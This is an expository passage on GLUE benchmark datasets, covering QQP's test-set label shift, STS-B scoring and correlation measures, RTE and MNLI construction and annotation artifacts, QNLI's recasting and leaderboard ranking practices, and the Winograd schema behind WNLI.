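Nangia and Bowman list an accuracy of 89.6% and an F1 of 72.7 for BigBird, a fine-tuned variant of BERT. The error rate *E* is therefore 0.104, and TP, the share of the test set that BigBird correctly labeled as duplicates, is 0.727 × 0.104 / 0.546, or 0.138. BigBird missed some other duplicates, but at most 10.4% of the test set, its total error rate. Duplicates must therefore make up between about 14% and 24% of the test set, compared with 37% of the training set.

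Neither Quora nor the GLUE team explained the change. The most likely reason is that Quora assembled the test set differently from the public data, whose balance it had set by adding negative examples. GLUE's 390,965 test pairs are almost exactly one sixth of the 2,345,795 in Kaggle's contest, so they probably came from there. Kaggle had added computer-generated pairs to the contest's test set to prevent cheating. Any that ended up in GLUE would also have lowered the share of duplicates, though Kaggle did not score them and they may never have had labels.

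The shift lowers F1 even for a program that works as well as before. Le and colleagues' BERT model found 89.3% of the duplicates in the development set and raised a false alarm on 7.8% of the other pairs, for an accuracy of 91.1% and an F1 of 88.1. If the same model judged 10,000 pairs of which only 2,000 were duplicates, at the same rates it would find 1,785 of them and raise 627 false alarms. Accuracy would barely change, at 91.6%, but F1 would fall to 80.9 because a larger share of the pairs would be non-duplicates, which are the source of false alarms.

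The actual drop was bigger. The BERT model that Nangia and Bowman list had an F1 of 72.1 on the test set. It was a different version of BERT, so the comparison is rough, but the test pairs are probably also harder or different in kind. A QQP score on the development set is a poor guide to the test score. For the GLUE team's simplest network, accuracy fell from 85.3% on the development set to 81.7% on the test set, and F1 fell from 82.0 to 61.4.

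### STS-B and its scale from 0 to 5

STS-B comes from SemEval, a yearly series of language technology contests that included an event on sentence similarity from 2012 to 2017. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, the report on the last event, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) selected English data from all six years so that researchers could compare their systems on one fixed set. It has 8,628 sentence pairs: 4,299 from news, 3,250 from image and video captions, and 1,079 from online forums. They left out other material, including dictionary definitions and students' answers.

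About a quarter of the STS-B test set (379 of the 1,379 pairs) comes from collections that do not appear in the training set. The largest of these collections consists of answers from question-and-answer forums. STS-B also takes 1,500 of its news pairs from MRPC, so GLUE contains some pairs twice, with a yes-or-no label in MRPC and a similarity score in STS-B.

Wang and colleagues give the scale as 1 to 5. Cer and colleagues define it as 0 to 5, with a description for each whole number:

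| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | completely equivalent | a bird bathes in the sink; "Birdie" washes itself in the water basin |
| 4 | mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences | two boys play video games; one sentence adds that they are on a couch |
| 3 | roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing | John says he is considered a witness, not a suspect; John says he is no longer a suspect |
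| 2 | not equivalent, but with some shared details | a group flies out of the nest; a group flies into it |
| 1 | not equivalent, but on the same topic | a woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
| 0 | completely dissimilar | a dog runs through snow; a racing driver drives through mud |

The GLUE paper is wrong that the STS-B scale starts at 1. STS-B includes all 250 English pairs from the 2017 contest, and one of them, about children watching a film and boys having their picture taken, has a score of 0.2.

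For the 2017 pairs, Cer and colleagues took image captions from SNLI, the older NLI dataset. The entailment labels on SNLI's own pairs would have given hints about similarity, so they made new pairs by adding up the word vectors in each sentence and matching sentences whose totals pointed in similar directions. Five experienced Mechanical Turk workers scored each pair, at a dollar for every 20 pairs, and the final score is the average of the five.

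As with MRPC, the mix of pairs depends on how they were chosen. The average score in the English data fell from 3.5 in 2012 to 2.3 in 2017, which Cer and colleagues attribute to changes in how the organisers selected and filtered the pairs.

The scores are averages, so they can take values such as 1.8. They also have an order. If people score a pair 5, a program that answers 4 has made a smaller mistake than one that answers 0, but treating the six levels as separate classes would count both answers as equally wrong. STS-B is therefore a regression task, meaning that the program has to predict a number.

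Graded scores can expose errors that a yes-or-no label might hide. Cer and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a man carrying a canoe with a dog and the other about a dog carrying a man in a canoe. People gave the pair 1.8, but four of the five leading systems listed in the paper gave it between 4.6 and 5.0, apparently because the sentences share nearly all their words.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

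If *x* is the human score of a pair, *y* the program's score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all pairs, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

The numerator grows when the program gives above-average scores to the pairs that people score above average. The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when the points (*x*, *y*) form a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation uses the same formula after replacing each score with its rank, so it measures only how well the program orders the pairs.

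Suppose five sentence pairs have human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a program scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson is 0.89 because the gap between the last two scores is too large. Neither measure penalises the program for using a scale from 0 to 1, as some of the contest entries did. A program whose scores were always one point too high would get 1 on both measures.

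The SemEval contests used Pearson correlation alone. The best system that Cer and colleagues list for STS-B combined neural networks with hand-designed features and scored 81.0 (the correlation times 100). The best of the GLUE team's first models, a set of general-purpose sentence vectors called GenSen, scored 79.3.

### Three rules for "the same meaning"

The raters for MRPC judged whether two sentences report roughly the same thing. Under Quora's principle, two questions match if the people asking them want to know the same thing, which in practice nearly means that one answer would serve both. The STS-B workers estimated how much of their meaning two sentences share.

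A made-up pair shows how much these standards can differ. "How do I renew my passport in Leeds?" and "How do I renew my passport in London?" need the same answer because British passport rules are national, so they are duplicates by Quora's principle. On the STS-B scale they would get a 3 or a 4, depending on whether the worker considers the city important. If the pair were news sentences, "The minister renewed her passport in Leeds" and "The minister renewed her passport in London", they would conflict, and an MRPC rater might well have judged them not equivalent.

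The result is different again for sums of money. If one sentence has a museum selling a painting for $2 million and another for $9 million, the MRPC raters would have seen the same tag in place of both amounts and probably accepted the pair as a paraphrase. STS-B would give the pair about a 3 because the difference is important. Two people who ask Quora whether $2 million or $9 million is a fair price for the painting need separate answers, so their questions are not duplicates.

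No cut-off on the STS-B scale would therefore reproduce the labels of the other two datasets. MRPC's labellers accepted pairs such as the reports on sudden oak death, which would score about 3 because one sentence lacks a substantial fact. Quora's labellers rejected the pair "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?", which would score 5.

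## Deciding whether one sentence follows from another: RTE and MNLI

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Maria sold her car to a neighbour" entails "Maria sold something", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because she could have sold something else. Researchers built two of GLUE's datasets, RTE and MNLI, to test this relation from the start. Experts made RTE in small batches between 2005 and 2009. Its labels are reliable, but it has very few training examples. Crowdworkers wrote MNLI in bulk several years later. It has plenty of examples, but many of them contain accidental clues to the answer.

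### What counts as entailment

RTE is named after Recognizing Textual Entailment, a series of contests that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. The organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini wanted a single test of the ability to recognise the same fact in different words, which search engines, question-answering programs and summarisers all need. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) they wrote that a text entails a hypothesis if the meaning of the hypothesis can be inferred from the text, "as would typically be interpreted by people". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives their later wording, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the text would conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

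Both versions rely on the judgement of ordinary readers, whereas in logic a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true. The RTE judges accepted conclusions that were very probable but not certain. One text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis says that he died in 1993. The pair counts as entailment, although the organisers concede that he might have been badly wounded and died the following year. Judges also ignored tense and could draw on common knowledge, such as that a country's capital lies in that country.

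If there is no entailment, the text may contradict the hypothesis or leave it open. These examples, with the texts shortened, come from the 2009 contest:

| Relation | Text (premise) | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A scholar discusses *The Grapes of Wrath*, Steinbeck's epic novel. | Steinbeck wrote *The Grapes of Wrath*. |
| Contradiction | A French court finds the Swedish car manufacturer Volvo guilty over the deaths of two schoolchildren. | Volvo is a car manufacturer from Finland. |
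| Neutral ("unknown" in RTE) | The Chinese provinces of Henan and Shandong report cases of a childhood disease. | Shandong is not far from Henan. |

The neutral hypothesis is true, since the two provinces share a border, but it does not follow from the text. A reader who knows Chinese geography might count the border as common knowledge and answer "entailment". The definition does not specify how much a typical reader knows.

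### How GLUE put RTE together

The contest annotators took their material from practical tasks. For question answering, they gave a program a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and picked a passage that it returned, in this case one about the Israeli prime minister's visit to Prague. They then turned the question and its answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". A wrong answer gave them a hypothesis that the passage did not entail. Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues write in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* that they based most of the 2006 pairs on the output of real systems to make the examples more realistic.

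GLUE merged four of the seven rounds:

| Round | Year | Development pairs | Test pairs | Agreement figure usually given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 | 2005 | 567 | 800 | 80% |
| RTE-2 | 2006 | 800 | 800 | 89.2% |
| RTE-3 | 2007 | 800 | 800 | 87.8% |
| RTE-5 | 2009 | 600 | 600 | 97.02% (from a different dataset) |

The test sets add up to the 3,000 test pairs in GLUE's RTE task. The development sets add up to 2,767 pairs, which matches the task's 2,490 training pairs plus its 277 development pairs.

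Wang and colleagues left out RTE-4 because it was not publicly available, and RTE-6 and RTE-7 because they "do not fit the standard NLI task". In RTE-6 and RTE-7, a program had to search a collection of documents for every sentence that entails a given hypothesis. RTE-5 had already tried this in a side task. One hypothesis there was that seven submariners were aboard the AS-28, a Russian mini-submarine, and one of the matching sentences was "It was carrying six sailors and a representative of the company that manufactured it". A reader needs the surrounding articles to know what "it" is, so the two sentences would make no sense as a GLUE pair.

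GLUE gives RTE two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". Wang and colleagues explain that they combined "neutral" and "contradiction" wherever a dataset had three labels. This affected only about 600 of the 5,767 pairs in GLUE's RTE, because RTE-1, RTE-2 and RTE-3 already had two labels in their main task. The affected pairs came from RTE-5, and Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues report in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that its 1,200 pairs were 50% entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction. The RTE-5 contest had also offered a two-label version.

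The merged class contains two rather different kinds of pair, neutral pairs and contradictions. In the RTE-5 test set, the text contains on average 77% of the hypothesis's words when it entails the hypothesis and 79% when it contradicts it, but only 62% when it does neither. A program that looks for shared words can therefore spot many neutral pairs but will tend to miss contradictions.

### How far the RTE judges agreed

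The agreement figures in the table come from Nangia and Bowman, and the last one doesn't belong with the others. Bentivogli and colleagues report 97.02% for the search task, after the judges had corrected their mistakes. It is also a different measure, kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In RTE-1, two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs and would have agreed on about 50% by guessing, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

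For the RTE-5 pairs that GLUE uses, the organisers say only that they dropped about 25% of the original pairs because three judges did not all agree. We can use that figure to estimate how often any two judges agreed. When three people answer yes or no and are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairings disagree, so the rate of disagreement between two judges is two thirds of the share of pairs dropped. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, dropped 19.2% of their pairs for disagreement, which implies 87.2% agreement, close to the 87.8% they measured. The same method gives about 83% for RTE-5. This estimate is rough because the RTE-5 judges had three labels to choose from, but it suggests that they agreed about as often as the judges in earlier rounds.

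All these rates describe the pairs before filtering. The organisers threw out every pair on which the judges disagreed, and some others that looked controversial. In RTE-1, this removed about a third of the original pairs. The remaining labels are reliable. One research group independently labelled the whole RTE-1 test set and matched 95% of the official answers, and Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers later scored 93.6% on GLUE's version of RTE. But the filtering also left RTE with few of the borderline cases that a program would meet in ordinary text.

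### How crowdworkers wrote MNLI

The RTE-5 experts created only about six pairs an hour, and at that rate MNLI's training set would have taken one person more than 65,000 hours. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, had crowdworkers write the hypotheses instead, a method they took from SNLI.

For each premise, which came from an existing text, one of 387 workers wrote three sentences about the situation it described: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, so the three classes were almost equal in size.

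MNLI's "definitely correct" is a stricter standard than RTE's "most likely true". The pair about the cardinal who probably died in 1993 would count as entailment in RTE, but a strict MNLI annotator could label it neutral.

The premises came from ten sources. Five of them supply the training set, and all ten appear in the development and test sets:

| In the training set | Only in the development and test sets |
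|---|---|
| fiction published between 1912 and 2010 | the public report of the 9/11 Commission |
| government reports, speeches, letters and press releases | transcripts of face-to-face conversations |
| articles from the magazine *Slate* | charities' fundraising letters |
| transcripts of telephone conversations | non-fiction books from Oxford University Press |
| Berlitz travel guides | *Verbatim*, short pieces on language for non-specialists |

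Test pairs from the left-hand column form the "matched" set and those from the right-hand column the "mismatched" set. GLUE averages the two accuracies. The mismatched set should show whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of text, but models score nearly as well on it as on the matched set. ESIM, one of the best models for the task in 2017, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, and BERT scored 86.7% and 85.9%. One likely reason is that only the premises come from new sources, while the same pool of workers wrote all the hypotheses under similar instructions.

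Williams and colleagues checked the development and test pairs by asking four more workers to label each one. Together with the writer's own label, this made five votes, and a label needed at least three to be accepted. To encourage care, the team labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid workers a dollar for each answer that matched theirs. About 1.8% of the pairs had no majority label. GLUE evidently dropped these, since its test set has 19,643 pairs, 1.8% fewer than the 20,000 in the original.

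Each training pair has only its writer's label, which nobody checked. Among the checked pairs, the majority label matched the writer's 92.6% of the time. If the training pairs are similar, a panel of five would not have confirmed the labels of about 29,000 of the 392,702.

### Hypotheses that give away the answer

In March 2018, a month before the first version of GLUE, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the label can often be predicted from the crowdworker's hypothesis alone. Without the premise, a hypothesis should give almost no information about the label, since "The man is asleep" could follow from one premise and contradict another. Two of the GLUE team, Levy and Bowman, were among the paper's co-authors.

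The researchers trained fastText, a simple program that classifies text by the words and word pairs it contains, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 53.9% of the matched MNLI pairs and 52.3% of the mismatched ones, while always giving the most common label scores about 35%. On SNLI it was right on 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label.

One SNLI premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The three hypotheses show where the clues come from:

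- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The worker made the premise vaguer.
- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker added a purpose that the premise doesn't mention.
- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker added a "not".

These are quick ways to write a sentence of the required kind, and many workers used the same ones. The instructions probably encouraged some of them. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of SNLI's entailed hypotheses.

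To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 80 of which are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The word then occurs with that label 0.80 / 0.33 = 2.4 times as often as expected by chance, and its PMI is log 2.4. The team added 100 to each count so that very rare words would not top the list. In MNLI, "some" and "various" are associated with entailment, "because" and "popular" with neutral, and "nothing" with contradiction. No single word reveals the label for much of the dataset. "Because" occurs in only 4.1% of neutral hypotheses and "nothing" in 1.4% of contradictions, so fastText must have combined many weak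 clues.

Two months later, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a version of the InferSent network that was given only the hypothesis. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them. The results below cover NLI datasets made in three different ways. The MNLI results are from its development sets.

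| Dataset | How researchers made it | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, matched | workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| SICK | workers labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | researchers recast a pronoun dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
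| SPR | researchers recast a dataset on the roles of people and things in events | 86.6% | 65.4% |

Relative to the baseline, the program gained most on datasets whose hypotheses workers had written on request. It doubled the baseline score on SNLI and beat it by more than half on MNLI, compared with about a third on SPR. Datasets built in other ways can also be predicted without the premise. On SPR, the program beat 80.6%, the best published result from systems that used the premise. Poliak and colleagues did not test RTE.

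The clues' effect on ordinary models, which read both sentences, is harder to establish. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they tried, scored 87.6% on the easy matched MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues and that the field had overestimated its progress.

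The gap supports them, although easy pairs may also be easier for other reasons. Still, DIIN got nearly two thirds of the hard pairs right, which it could hardly have done without using the premise. FastText gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that had learned only the same clues would score close to zero on them.

Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that the clues do not make any single example wrong, since a dog really is an animal. They attribute the problem to the mix of examples and would rather balance the clues across the labels. GLUE uses MNLI unchanged, but Wang and colleagues did test a hypothesis-only model on their own diagnostic set, where it scored near chance.

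Another approach changes the training instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts from a hypothesis-only model built on ELECTRA, a pretrained network. Product-of-experts training generally multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a biased model, such as this one, before calculating the error. If the biased model correctly gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 from the hypothesis alone, the error is small even if the main model is unsure. The main model therefore learns little from that pair and mostly learns from pairs that require the premise.

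A program can also use the overlap in words between the two sentences as a clue. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MNLI shows a similar trend. The HANS test of 2019 checks whether a model treats shared words as proof of entailment.

### Pairs on which people disagree

All five annotators agreed on only 58.2% of MNLI's development and test pairs. RTE's organisers kept only pairs on which all the judges agreed. The same rule would have removed more than 40% of these MNLI pairs, though five people are less likely to agree than RTE's two or three judges.

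Some disagreements are mistakes, but others arise because the label depends on how much guessing a reader allows. Williams and colleagues give an example with the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Three of the four checkers chose neutral and one chose entailment. Lacto-vegetarians eat dairy, so the hypothesis is a reasonable guess at this person's motives.

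Similar cases arose in RTE-3, where judges mostly disagreed when the hypothesis was slightly more specific than the text, or stated as fact what the text gave as someone's opinion. Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues report in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that judges using three labels could not always agree whether a text contradicted a hypothesis or merely failed to support it. This problem does not arise in GLUE's version of RTE, which has only two labels, but it remains in MNLI, which has three.

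Even textbook examples are open to argument. A survey of language benchmarks by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) illustrates entailment with "I enjoy research work" and "I like reading research papers". Many people enjoy research but dislike reading papers, so the pair is neutral by MNLI's standard, though the second sentence is perhaps likely enough to count as entailed by RTE's.

Sentence pairs that people label differently account for many of the errors on MNLI. Nangia and Bowman had five new crowdworkers label a sample of the test pairs. Their majority label matched the official one on 92.0% of the matched pairs, and on 98.5% of those where all five agreed. BERT's accuracy also rose, from 86.7% on the whole matched set to 96.4% on the pairs with full agreement. Its gain on the mismatched set was about half as large, and the samples held at most 500 pairs, so the exact size of these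 gains is uncertain. Still, once a model's accuracy on MNLI reaches the high eighties, a good part of any further gain must come from pairs that people disagree on.

### Training on MNLI first, then on RTE

People do about equally well on the two tasks, scoring 93.6% on RTE and 92.0% and 92.8% on the two halves of MNLI. BERT scored 70.1% on RTE, about 16 points below its MNLI result, even though RTE has only two labels. Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap to RTE's smaller training set, which has 2,500 pairs compared with MNLI's 393,000. When they fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 MNLI pairs, its accuracy on MNLI fell to between 66% and 69%.

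On RTE, BERT did no better than much older systems. In the four original contests, the best systems that answered every question scored 58.6%, 75.4%, 80.0% and 73.5%, an average of about 72% when weighted by test set size. This comparison favors the older systems because it picks a different winner for each round, but none of them used a large pretrained network.

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, found a simple remedy. They took a pretrained BERT, fine-tuned it on a large labelled dataset, replaced its final layer (the part that outputs the answer) and fine-tuned it again on RTE. The new layer is necessary because MNLI has three possible answers and RTE two. Everything else that the model learned on the first dataset carries over. They tried four datasets for the extra step:

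| Extra training before RTE | Accuracy on the RTE development set |
|---|---|
| none | 70.0% |
| MNLI | 83.4% |
| SNLI | 80.1% |
| QQP | 74.7% |
| telling real sentences from ones with swapped words | 59.6% |

Whether the extra training helped depended on the task. The two NLI datasets helped most, and the Quora questions, which also require comparing two sentences, helped somewhat, but the swapped-words task made BERT much worse. After training on MNLI, BERT reached 82.7% with at most 1,000 RTE examples, far above the 70.0% it reached with all 2,490 and no extra training.

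The development scores need some caution. Fine-tuning BERT on so few pairs is unstable, so Phang and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times from different random starting points and reported the best run. In another experiment, plain BERT trained on the same RTE pairs scored 74.0% instead of 70.0%, apparently through luck alone. On the test set, which is a better guide, MNLI raised the score from 70.1% to 80.1%, or about 300 more correct answers out of 3,000.

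A model that had learned only the giveaway words and other habits of MNLI's crowdworkers should have gained little on RTE, where experts derived the hypotheses from search queries, quiz questions and news reports. Word overlap does not explain the gain either, since Bentivogli and colleagues found that a simple method based on it scores only between 54% and 62% on the RTE rounds. BERT must have learned something more general from MNLI about how a hypothesis relates to its premise.

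RTE counts for a ninth of the GLUE score, so a ten-point gain on it raises the overall score by 1.1 points. Phang and colleagues chose the best extra training dataset for each task and raised BERT's GLUE score from 80.4 to 81.8, the highest at the time. About four fifths of that gain came from RTE.

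## Two datasets rebuilt as sentence pairs: QNLI and WNLI

The GLUE team made the other two NLI tasks by recasting, which means converting a dataset made for one kind of task into examples of another. QNLI comes from reading-comprehension questions, in which a program has to choose a phrase from a paragraph. WNLI comes from pronoun puzzles, in which it has to choose the person or thing that a pronoun stands for. GLUE split each choice into separate yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences. That step caused most of the problems with the two tasks, and the teams that later did best on them largely turned the questions back into choices.

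Recasting was an established idea by 2018, and the RTE annotators had already done it by hand. Wang and colleagues followed newer work that converts datasets by rule. A rule can convert a hundred thousand examples with little effort, and no new labelling is needed because the original dataset already contains the answers. However, Wang and colleagues warn that because GLUE marks every pair separately, a score on either recast dataset doesn't measure how well a program would do on the original task.

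### How a SQuAD question becomes QNLI pairs

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote each question so that a phrase in the paragraph answers it, and a program has to find that phrase.

One question in QNLI, as shown on Hugging Face, is "How many people live in Nigeria?" Suppose its paragraph had three sentences. The first below is the real answer sentence, shortened. The other two and all the similarity figures are invented.

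| Sentence | Contains the answer? | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| With approximately 182 million inhabitants, Nigeria is the most populous country in Africa. | yes | 0.88 |
| Many people who live in Nigeria speak Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. | no | 0.95 |
| The federation has 36 states. | no | 0.70 |

Wang and colleagues converted the questions in three steps:

1. They paired the question with each sentence of its paragraph. A pair gets the label "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer and "not entailment" if it doesn't.
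2. They measured how similar each sentence is to the question. For this they took the vectors of its words from GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and averaged them. They did the same for the question and compared the averages.
3. They kept every case in which the most similar sentence does not contain the answer. They then added an equal number of cases in which the answer sentence is the most similar but another sentence comes a close second.

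The usual way to compare two such averages, *q* for the question and *s* for the sentence, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *s*) = Σ *q*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (√Σ *q*ᵢ² × √Σ *s*ᵢ²)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The sentence about languages repeats nearly every word of the Nigeria question, so their average word vectors are very close. The Nigeria question is one of the cases the team kept because the wrong sentence scores higher than the right one.

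Another QNLI question asks for the latest legal closing time on Sundays in English pubs as of 2000. The answer sentence mentions pubs, Sundays and the year 2000, so it was probably the sentence in its paragraph most similar to the question. The conversion keeps such a question only if another sentence in the paragraph, perhaps about closing times in another period, is nearly as similar in wording.

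Because the two groups are the same size, picking the sentence most similar to the question finds the answer sentence for half of the questions, which is no better than choosing at random between the two candidates.

### What the conversion lost and gained

The pub sentence gives two closing times, 11 pm in general and 10:30 pm on Sundays. In SQuAD, a program that answers 11 pm gets the question wrong. In QNLI, the program only has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer, so it can be right even if it confuses the two times.

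The pairs also leave out the surrounding text. One question asks how Syria's economy was doing "under the arrangement", and the answer sentence describes Nasser's socialist measures in response to a worsening economy. The label is "entailment", but neither sentence explains what the arrangement was. QNLI also uses "entailment" loosely, to mean that the sentence contains the answer. A question can't be true or false, so nothing can entail it in the sense that RTE and MNLI use.

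Wang and colleagues weigh two advantages against this. In SQuAD, the answer is somewhere in the paragraph, so a program can pick the likeliest phrase, whereas a QNLI sentence may not contain the answer. The selection step also makes words shared by the question and the sentence an unreliable clue.

Some word-level clues remained, though. The selection step had used averaged word vectors to cancel out similarity as a clue, but in the GLUE team's first experiments, a classifier that saw only averaged word vectors still scored 75.1% on QNLI. It may have learned, for instance, that a "how many" question goes with a sentence containing a number. The best model in those experiments scored 82.3%.

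BERT also needed unusually little training data for QNLI. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on only 500 examples of each task, its accuracy fell by about 25 points on matched MNLI but still reached 85.7% on QNLI. They suggest this is partly because BERT's pretraining text includes English Wikipedia, the source of the QNLI sentences.

### The flaw in the first release

The GLUE team withdrew the first release of QNLI on 30 January 2019 and replaced it. Their paper mentions an artifact in the old release but doesn't describe it. The clearest evidence of what it was comes from a Microsoft paper, *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019). It presented MT-DNN, which starts from BERT and then trains on all the GLUE tasks together.

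MT-DNN does not ask whether a sentence contains the answer. It gives each of a question's candidate sentences a relevance score, written Rel, and picks the highest. During training it turns the scores into a probability for the correct sentence *A*⁺:

P(*A*⁺ | *Q*) = exp(γ Rel(*Q*, *A*⁺)) / Σ exp(γ Rel(*Q*, *A*))

The sum runs over all candidates for question *Q*, and Liu and colleagues set the constant γ to 1. Training increases this probability.

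Suppose a model gives the answer sentence a score of −0.2 and its rival −1.0. If it judges each sentence alone, the standard formula 1 / (1 + exp(−Rel)) gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.27. Both are below one half, so it answers "not entailment" twice and gets one pair wrong. If it ranks them, the answer sentence gets 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.37) = 0.69, and the model labels both pairs correctly. The scores are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes only from using the fact that exactly one of the sentences must be correct.

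On the development set of QNLI's first release, BERT judged 90.5% of the pairs correctly. The same model scored 96.1% when trained to rank, and MT-DNN scored 97.4%. On the replacement release, MT-DNN's lead over BERT shrank to half a point, 92.9% to 92.4%.

The likely explanation is that the first release kept a question's two sentences together. It had about 119,000 pairs, more than the number of questions in SQuAD, so many questions must appear more than once. A program could find the two pairs with the same question, compare them, and answer "entailment" for exactly one. This would bring back the assumption that the conversion was meant to remove, that the answer is always present.

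The replacement apparently separated many of these partners. It is slightly smaller, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.qnli* lists an odd number of pairs in each of the training, development and test sets, so at least one pair in each set has no partner there.

### Why ranking survived the fix

Entrants looked for the missing partners elsewhere. *RoBERTa* (2019), a paper on an improved way of pretraining BERT, reports that recent leaderboard entries took candidate sentences from the training set and compared them with one another. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on making fine-tuned models more robust, describes matching questions across the sets and labelling the higher-scoring sentence "entailment". The Microsoft team used both releases. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes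 training MT-DNN to rank on the withdrawn training data and to classify on the new data, then merging the two sets of answers. The test score rose from 93.1% for the earlier MT-DNN to 96.0%, though other changes to the training contributed.

A partner from the training set is especially useful because its label is public. A model trained on the partner will usually score it correctly, which makes the comparison with the test sentence easy. An entrant could even skip the model, since a partner labelled "entailment" implies that the test pair is "not entailment", but the published descriptions mention only comparing scores.

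The RoBERTa team wrote that ranking "significantly simplifies the task" and makes results incomparable with BERT's. They ranked for their test submission but judged each pair alone on the development set, and so did the team behind *XLNet* (2019), another successor to BERT:

| Model | Development set, each pair judged alone | Test set, sentences ranked |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 93.9% | 98.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% | 98.9% |

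Some of the gap has causes other than ranking. RoBERTa's test entry, for example, combined several models, while its development score comes from single ones. But BERT's scores on the two sets are almost the same (92.4% and 92.7%), so the test set is not much easier, and ranking must account for a good part of the difference. A gain of four points on QNLI adds nearly half a point to the GLUE score, and RoBERTa took first place from XLNet by a tenth of a point.

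Ranking sentences is a sensible way to answer questions, but it uses information from other examples in the benchmark, and GLUE's task was to judge one pair. SuperGLUE, the GLUE team's next benchmark, prohibits sharing information across test examples. Nobody corrected the scores on GLUE itself. By January 2022 the best QNLI result was 99.2%. Crowdworkers hired by Nangia and Bowman had scored 91.2%, but they judged each pair alone and worked on the first release of the dataset. Much of the eight-point lead may therefore reflect an easier version of the task.

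### The Winograd Schema Challenge

WNLI goes back to a test that Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011 to find out whether a program has common sense. The example that Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) use in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* is this:

- The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too **large**.
- The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too **small**.

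In the first version "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second it refers to the suitcase. A Winograd schema must mention two parties and contain a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. It must also contain a special word that, when replaced by an alternative, changes what the pronoun refers to. Finally, finding the answer must require common sense, in this case some idea of how trophies fit into suitcases.

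Changing the special word from "large" to "small" changes the correct answer. A program that relies on the general topic and ignores this difference gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of the two sentences right.

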